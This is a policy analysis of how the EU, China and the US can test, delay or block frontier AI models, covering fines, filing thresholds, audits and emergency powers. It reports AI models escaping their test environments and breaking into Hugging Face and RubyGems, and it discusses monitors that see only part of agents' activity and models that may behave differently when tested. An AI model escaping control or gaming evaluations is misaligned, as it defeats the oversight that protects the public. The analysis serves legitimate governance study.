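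Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land notes. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

The implementing regulation also contains something close to a power to refuse a release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do this only if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This differs from pre-release approval because the launch goes ahead unless the Commission finds a reason to stop it.

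A developer might also challenge the order in court. The power appears in a procedural regulation, and the developer could argue that the AI Act itself provides only for requests. No court has had to decide this, since the Commission is not known to have used the power.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, reportedly to more than 30 providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the supervisors "very cooperative" before August, but he reads the requests as a sign that the supervisors now expect companies to be ready.

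Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, and under a voluntary scheme it could only have asked again.

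Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

### Do the powers reach unreleased models?

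It is unclear whether the Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who spoke to the press think this exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority.

The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The code of practice also covers development before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release too.

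Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. A model that escapes from a test has not reached the market but can still damage real systems. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape is not planned.

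The Commission's reading is sensible for a model that the developer later releases, because a risk assessment that ignored what happened in training would be of little use. It is harder to defend for a model that the developer never intends to sell. The Commission could not withdraw such a model from the market, so it would have to rely on requests for information or safeguards, and the developer could dispute the legal basis for those requests.

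Even a successful withdrawal might not prevent another incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. Pandit suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they might require, such as cutting models off from the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

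For high-risk systems, the Act uses the EU's method for regulating lifts and medical devices. Before selling a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU rules. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

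Who carries out the assessment depends on the system:

- **Most systems in sensitive fields**, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and migration, need only a self-assessment. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, and no outsider has to confirm the result.
- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces, may be self-assessed if the provider has fully applied official European standards. If those standards don't exist or the provider has not applied them fully, it needs an outside body. When the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor does the assessment.
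- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that the law on that product already requires. In most cases this involves an outside body, which checks the AI requirements at the same time.

The outside body, called a notified body, is usually a private testing or certification company that a member state has examined, designated and notified to the Commission. The provider chooses the notified body and pays its fees, as in Illinois, but the member state can withdraw the designation if the body stops meeting the legal standards for competence and independence.

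For a biometric system, the notified body may examine the training and test data, ask for further evidence and run its own tests. If other methods prove insufficient, it can also ask for access to the trained model. If it finds that the system does not meet the requirements, it must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. The provider then cannot legally put the system on the EU market. It can appeal, or it can correct the fault and reapply. If the fault lies in the training data, it must retrain the system before reapplying. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, so a provider can't take a refused system to a more lenient body without that body knowing.

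If the notified body can't finish its work, it can't issue a certificate, and the system can't be sold without one. But a developer can launch a general-purpose model before its evaluation is finished, as long as the developer can still justify its judgment that the risk is acceptable.

Even after a high-risk system is certified, national authorities can order its correction, withdrawal or recall if it turns out to be dangerous or to break the rules. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw its certificate.

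These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover high-risk systems in sensitive fields from August 2026 and those in regulated products from August 2027, but in July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A medical device with AI still needs approval under medical device law, but nobody can yet be refused a certificate for failing the AI Act's requirements.

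### A flaw found two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer has signed the code and plans to launch a frontier model on 15 March. On 1 March an outside evaluator reports that a filter meant to block questions about biological weapons fails when a user spreads the request over several conversations.

The developer must take the finding into account and decide again whether the risk is acceptable. It has already confirmed its framework, so it must judge the flaw by criteria that the AI Office should have or will soon receive. It could still rewrite the criteria, but it would have to send the AI Office a record of how and why it changed them. If the risk is unacceptable, the code commits the developer to fix the filter, restrict the release or postpone it. If the developer concludes that its monitoring would catch such users anyway, it can launch on 15 March.

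Neither the developer nor the evaluator has to warn the AI Office before the launch. The office might still hear of the flaw through its channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It could then ask for information, test the model or, if the danger were serious enough, prepare an interim order to stop the launch. It could not impose a fine in time, because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. If the office did nothing, the launch would be lawful as long as the developer had met its duties under Article 55. If the developer had not met them, the Commission could later fine it and demand that it withdraw the model.

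Suppose the company also sells two high-risk systems and the rules for them already apply. One ranks job applicants. The other identifies people from camera footage, and the company has not fully applied the European standards for it. Two weeks before launch, an outsider finds that staff cannot reliably override either system's decisions, which breaches the human oversight requirement.

| Product | Who must act | Who may act | Can the launch go ahead? |
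|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | The developer reassesses the risk | The AI Office can ask questions, test the model or order interim measures | Yes, if the developer can justify the risk as acceptable and the AI Office does not step in |
| Recruitment system | The provider corrects the fault before declaring conformity | A national authority can investigate and order a withdrawal | Not lawfully until the provider fixes the fault, but no outsider has to check first |
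| Face recognition system | The notified body refuses the certificate | The provider can appeal, or fix the fault and reapply | No, the provider must first get a certificate |

A company that launched a recruitment system before December 2027 would not need a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Even after that date, the rules would generally apply to the system only if its design changed significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

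### Too few people and too little time

The AI Office is small for what it has to supervise. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. According to a report by Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the 140 people in the whole office worked on AI safety. The staff must monitor dozens of providers, the largest of which release a new model every few months.

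Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the Commission has the legal powers but must give the office the political backing, resources and expertise to use them. After the attack on Hugging Face, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The office depends on companies to report their own accidents, so it needs enough staff to notice when a report is missing.

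The Commission answers that it has "everything in place" to enforce the safeguards. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and can bring in outside experts for evaluations. Its *Call for participants* also asks specialists for advice on embedded evaluations. This answer is reasonable on the Commission's powers but weak on how fast it can act. The Commission took two years to fine X, and a frontier model may be obsolete much sooner than that. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls the August requests a "necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act.

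The delays have also drawn criticism. For a year, the Commission could not enforce developers' duties, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that this gave developers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The Commission justified postponing the high-risk rules by pointing out that the technical standards were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the requirements meant, and more makers of biometric systems would have needed a notified body. Member states were also behind, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

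### What the voluntary code can require

Developers don't have to sign the code. Meta refused when it came out in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act does not explicitly require outside evaluation, so a critic could conclude that it is optional for any company that doesn't sign.

The safety chapter is a voluntary tool for meeting compulsory duties, according to a statement by the experts who led its drafting, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with Article 55, and the Commission can ask why it used no outside evaluator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence what people expect of developers worldwide.

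A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law, but the code gives the Commission less to enforce than a statute would. It states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and breaking it does not automatically prove a violation. If a developer launched a model without the outside evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the developer's other tests had not met the general duty to assess systemic risk. That would take longer than showing that a required certificate was missing.

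## China's security assessment before public launch

In China, a company needs the state's consent before it offers many kinds of generative AI service to the public. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which several ministries issued in July 2023. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the process. It is officially called "filing", but in practice it is more than notification, because the company cannot launch the service until the CAC accepts the filing. A frontier model behind a European chatbot does not need this kind of consent.

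### Which services have to file

The April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public. Article 17 of the final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). A general chatbot clearly meets that condition, but a tool that only sorts invoices probably doesn't. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a similar condition in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which officials feared could manipulate public opinion.

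The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and internal applications, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) points out. A developer can therefore train a model and let its own staff use it without filing anything, and could also run internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

If an app only calls a model that has already been through the process, it registers with the local office of the CAC and doesn't need a national filing.

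### From the company's own test to a filing number

A company first has its service assessed against TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024 that is available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Under the standard, the company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. The national office decides whether to accept the application, so a lenient assessment isn't enough to put a service on the market.

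One model may need more than one filing. Baidu, for example, registered ERNIE once for its consumer app and website and again for its products for business customers, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

Article 17 sets no deadline for the review, and the service cannot launch until the review is finished. A provider that launches anyway risks penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA translation) lets officials issue a warning and order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. Unfiled services are fairly easy to spot because apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

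### What a service has to score

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing. They included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies that have to pass the test therefore helped write the standard. They all face the same thresholds, however, whereas in Illinois each developer will write its own framework.

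The figures below come from the English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean in each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
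| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Whether training data is clean | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of the data by software | At least 96% and 98% clean respectively |

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others.

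The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether. It has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

The 90 per cent threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't meet it by filtering a bad model's answers. The standard has separate requirements for the surrounding safeguards, such as detecting prohibited requests and suspending users who keep making them.

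### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a chatbot with the smallest permitted samples. People find prohibited content in 85 of 1,000 answers, and software finds it in 70 of another 1,000. The chatbot passes both checks, with scores of 91.5 and 93 per cent. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 per cent. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. It therefore fails this part of the assessment, because it must meet every requirement.

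The company retrains the chatbot to be less cautious. The new version refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it fails again because it refuses 284 of those it should refuse, one fewer than it needs. A third version refuses 14 of the questions it should answer and 286 of those it should refuse, and passes if its other scores have held up.

These thresholds apply to averages, which can hide a complete failure on one subject. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern a particular risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot that gave a prohibited answer to all 25 and made no other mistakes would score 97.5 per cent. The refusal test might also miss the problem. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank concern that risk, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and a chatbot that answered all 12 but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96 per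 cent. This may be tolerable for insulting remarks about people's home regions, but not for instructions on making a biological weapon, since an attacker needs only one subject on which the model reliably helps.

Companies also have some control over how hard the test is, because they build the question banks. The standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, so a high score may partly reflect practice on similar questions. The CAC's reviewers can ask different questions, but the CAC doesn't publish their results. Companies must update the banks at least monthly and reassess the model themselves after an important update.

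### Catastrophic risks

None of the 31 categories is specifically about biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though some dangerous answers would count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. The main test judges a model's answers to questions, so it doesn't measure whether an agent could find and exploit software flaws over several hours, or whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The standard also requires developers to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to monitor for malicious inputs, but these checks concern attacks on the model more than harm the model could do to others.

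A model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview could therefore meet the content thresholds easily if its answers were polite and lawful. A filing number is some evidence that a chatbot avoids prohibited content, but almost none about dangers the assessor never tested for, even though the state had full power to refuse the launch.

Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to these dangers. In September 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, came out the same month and extends to AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that,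 since its rules on generative AI, the CAC has preferred to exert influence by updating this framework rather than rushing to issue new binding rules.

Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark addresses concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are real but not catastrophic problems. As far as is known, neither the framework nor the benchmark has made testing for catastrophic risk a condition of filing.

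### Open-weight models

The Interim Measures regulate services, so they are poorly suited to open-weight models. A company needs a filing to offer its model to the Chinese public as a chatbot. Publishing the model's files is separate from offering that service, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards that the assessor tested.

The Chinese government has recently taken more interest in open model releases. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Days earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself or installs it on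 servers abroad, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

This is a check on where Chinese technology goes, and safety seems to be at most a secondary aim. But the government could also use it to demand a safety test before the files can no longer be recalled. The White House, by contrast, reportedly planned to exempt open-weight models from its own testing.

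### Approvals, delays and refusals

By the end of June 2026, 988 generative AI services had been filed and 598 apps registered, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 services and 955 apps by 31 October. The number of filed services grew by 257 in those four months, or about two a day.

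These figures cover only the services that passed. The CAC's notice doesn't give the number of applications, refusals or withdrawals, or any waiting times. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a pass rate, or tell whether the regulator often rejects services or mostly sends companies back to fix them. Companies have little reason to publicise a failure.

Apple's case gives some idea of how long a foreign company may wait. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, but the CAC didn't register it for iPhones in China until July 2026 (Sellers, *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*, 2026). The review may not explain the whole delay, since Apple also needed local partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026). A further filing, for tablets and laptops, followed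 in November (Yicai, *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*, 2026).

Most of the penalties made public in 2026 did not concern the security assessment. Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) likewise links the year's stricter enforcement to labelling and to new sector-specific rules.

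### A workable gate or a tool of censorship?

Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests in its title that the state already has a way to hold back a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview, if China produces one. More than a thousand Chinese services have gone through approval before release, which supports this view. That number, and the fact that Chinese developers still make the best open-weight models, also count against Western companies' frequent argument that such approval would be too slow.

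But the process is quick partly because the test is simple. A small team can check a few thousand short answers much faster than METR could study automated research at Anthropic. China's experience shows that a government can make companies wait for permission, but not that it could examine catastrophic risks at a rate of two services a day. It might not have to, since very few of those services run on a new frontier model.

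The other view is that the regime exists to protect the Communist Party. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* argues that generative AI threatens the Party's control over information, though it also mentions concerns about privacy, safety and fairness, and Beijing's fear of missing the technology's benefits. The test is good evidence for this view, because subversion of state power comes first on its list of risks and political content gets more than twice as many questions per risk as privacy. The test is aimed mainly at speech, unlike California's SB 1047, a bill aimed at mass casualties to which ChinaTalk's title compares the regime.

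Both views are largely right, because the power to refuse a launch is separate from the reasons for using it. Another government could copy the procedure and test for cyberattacks instead of subversion. China publishes its criteria but not its refusals. Another government would need to publish both, or the public could not tell whether officials were blocking a model because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient.

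In practice, the assessment may be less strict than the written standard. CSET's editors question how far regulators can enforce its more demanding parts, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid release of new models in China.

### Plans for the whole life cycle

China still has no national law specifically on AI. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) also reports government plans for safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the entire life cycle of AI, and for laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.

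Wang connected safety to a series of AI incidents around the world that year. In Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang says no company or country can deal with the problem alone, and calls for joint work on safety standards and for countries to warn one another of vulnerabilities and risks.

Standards for the whole life cycle could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out. Their effect would depend on whether they were binding and who checked compliance. A recommended standard for training would have little force unless something like the filing requirement supported it. Caixin reports no date for the law or the standards.

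## The White House accord and the bills that would let the US government block a model

Chinese companies need the state's consent before they can offer a chatbot to the public, but no American law requires this of frontier developers. In September 2026 the Trump administration settled on a voluntary accord, in which companies promise to bring in outside auditors and otherwise police themselves. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model, but none has passed.

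### The accord's four layers

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general, so the accord covers the frontier models that companies already sell.

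The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), it commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into other systems.
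2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

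The controls apply during training, so the audit should cover models that the company has not released, which makes it broader than a check at launch. But the auditor judges whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitor to read a tenth of its agents' activity, a monitor that reads a tenth is working as intended. An auditor could object that a tenth is too little, but the accord does not require auditors to consider whether it is enough. The Illinois audit has the same weakness.

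The accord has no penalty for breaking it and no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse the models. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims and would be a more natural agency to pursue a company that broke a public safety promise.

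The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start".

### Auditors by the end of December

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The first report, by Semafor, still described the accord as nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House published the commitments that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

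| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors, whose meeting the company only "aims" to hold by then | 31 January 2027 |

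The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards the auditors will apply. An early start could be useful if the auditors help improve the standards, though they would then be reviewing rules they had helped write. The standards are internal, so the six companies may produce six different sets, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices.

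Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive no findings until 2028. The board committee might have no audit report at its first meeting in January, and the companies have promised only to aim for that meeting.

The deadline may change little for some signatories. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessors as meeting the accord, and its parent foundation has an independent safety committee. Anthropic has worked with METR for more than a year. It is unclear whether such evaluators count as "hired", since METR took no fee for its autumn visit to Anthropic and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. However, the original accord called only for companies to "partner" with an auditor or evaluator. Meeting the deadline requires more of xAI, which had no defined decision-maker or oversight body for its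 safety framework in the summer. The December list names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in xAI's place.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitors miss all the activity of one group of internal agents. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure that managers fix it. If they don't, the committee has broken the accord, but no outsider has a right to be told. The published commitments do not require the company to publish the audit, send it to the government, or hold back a model until the fault is fixed. They also don't cover cases where an auditor cannot finish the audit. The audit is therefore advisory, though the accord usefully adds a named group of directors who can't later claim they weren't informed.

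### Compulsory tests that cannot stop a release

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would give the government a larger role by requiring the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the proposal provision by provision.

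1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and funds it. Compulsory testing begins once the centre has enough expertise and staff.
2. CAISI tests a new model's capabilities and safeguards and judges what risk remains.
3. It recommends changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments".
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, for lack of staff or computing power, for example, the developer may release the model "without penalty".

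The third and fourth steps amount to a comply-or-explain duty. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks, because the developer has to respond publicly to the findings and can still be liable for severe harm. It is weakest for catastrophes, since a lawsuit can't undo an attack with a biological weapon.

The fifth step weakens the duty further, making it what Khan calls "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". Suppose the law allows 30 days for a test, and CAISI can test two models a month. Four developers submit models on 1 March. By 31 March CAISI has tested two of them, and the developers of the other two can release them without having to answer any government findings. A developer could also gain by submitting a model when it knows CAISI is busy.

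Some deadline makes sense, because without one officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the test, and wouldn't have to give a reason that a court could review. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. With 30 more days, CAISI would finish all four tests in the example by the end of April, and the developers would still know by what date they could launch. This seems clearly better than OpenAI's version, as long as Congress also pays for enough testers. An earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year, ten times what the centre receives now. Khan expects competing with AI companies for experts to be harder than paying for computing power.

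OpenAI also wants yearly outside audits and periodic technical assessments by private organisations that CAISI would certify. Those organisations barely exist yet. Khan suggests that the government might do better to conduct the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. It would not depend on fees from the companies it assesses, and could work more closely with classified information about weapons.

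Timing is another problem. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws at once and CAISI then needed three years to build up its testing, Illinois would lose its audits before any federal test replaced them.

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a much stronger plan, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. The leading companies therefore disagree about whether the government should have a veto. Khan compares Anthropic's plan with the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

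### Two reviews under the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress have gone further than OpenAI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for H.R. 9925, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. They introduced the bill in July 2026, and it was still in committee in September.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of outside review. One closely follows the Illinois audit. The other, which Illinois does not require, examines whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

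| | Compliance audit | Assessment of adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by figures for the past 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Reviewer | A third party that the developer chooses | An organisation that the developer chooses from those with a government licence |
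| Main question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the assessors and could revoke their licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and have a sound plan for testing. Developers would have to give licensed assessors access to staff, systems and records. The assessments would expressly cover a developer's internal use of its models.

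An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule would discourage assessors from withholding their conclusions, as some auditors of European platforms have done. But it might also lead assessors to protect themselves by recommending every remedy they could think of.

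Under the bill's definition of "adequate", a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple calculation, a model that was certain to bring $50 billion in benefits but had a one in ten chance of causing a $200 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss would be $20 billion. Most people would probably not accept those odds, especially if the benefits went mainly to the company and its customers while others bore the loss. The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would instead have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, a vaguer standard but one under which large profits would not justify a large danger.

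The assessments would also start slowly. If Congress passed the July text on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first assessor able to take a client got its licence in October 2027, the largest developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the spring of 2029. The simpler compliance audits would begin by January 2028, the same month as in Illinois.

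Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that went 100 days without its required audit could be fined up to $100 million, a hundred times the Illinois limit for a first violation. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

### What would trigger a block

Neither review could stop a model by itself. An assessor without enough access would have to describe the limits on its access in its report, but the developer could keep using and releasing models in the meantime. A separate section would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

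The July text defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could act before anyone is hurt. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to it by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

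Events in 2026 suggest how high this threshold is. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they escaped their developer's control, which is one of the three ways. OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 72 hours. But to suspend the company, the Secretary would also have needed grounds to expect harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been enough without a similar danger. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the few minor software flaws that preceded the order against Fable 5 would not have been enough either, though officials could have argued that the model's wider hacking ability risked far greater harm.

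The emergency power is suited to a danger the government can already see. A model with unproven safeguards would still go on sale, and the government would have to discover any danger afterwards.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards but would still let the government block dangerous models.

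### Evaluators inside companies, or approval before release

Two newer proposals would involve the government earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promise due process for companies. They are still taking advice on the bill's wording, so they have time to settle how much evidence an emergency order needs and how quickly a company can appeal. Neither point was settled when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 in June.

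According to Transformer, the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators would resemble the embedded assessors at OpenAI, except that the company could not choose them or end the arrangement. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, during which frontier developers could release several more models.

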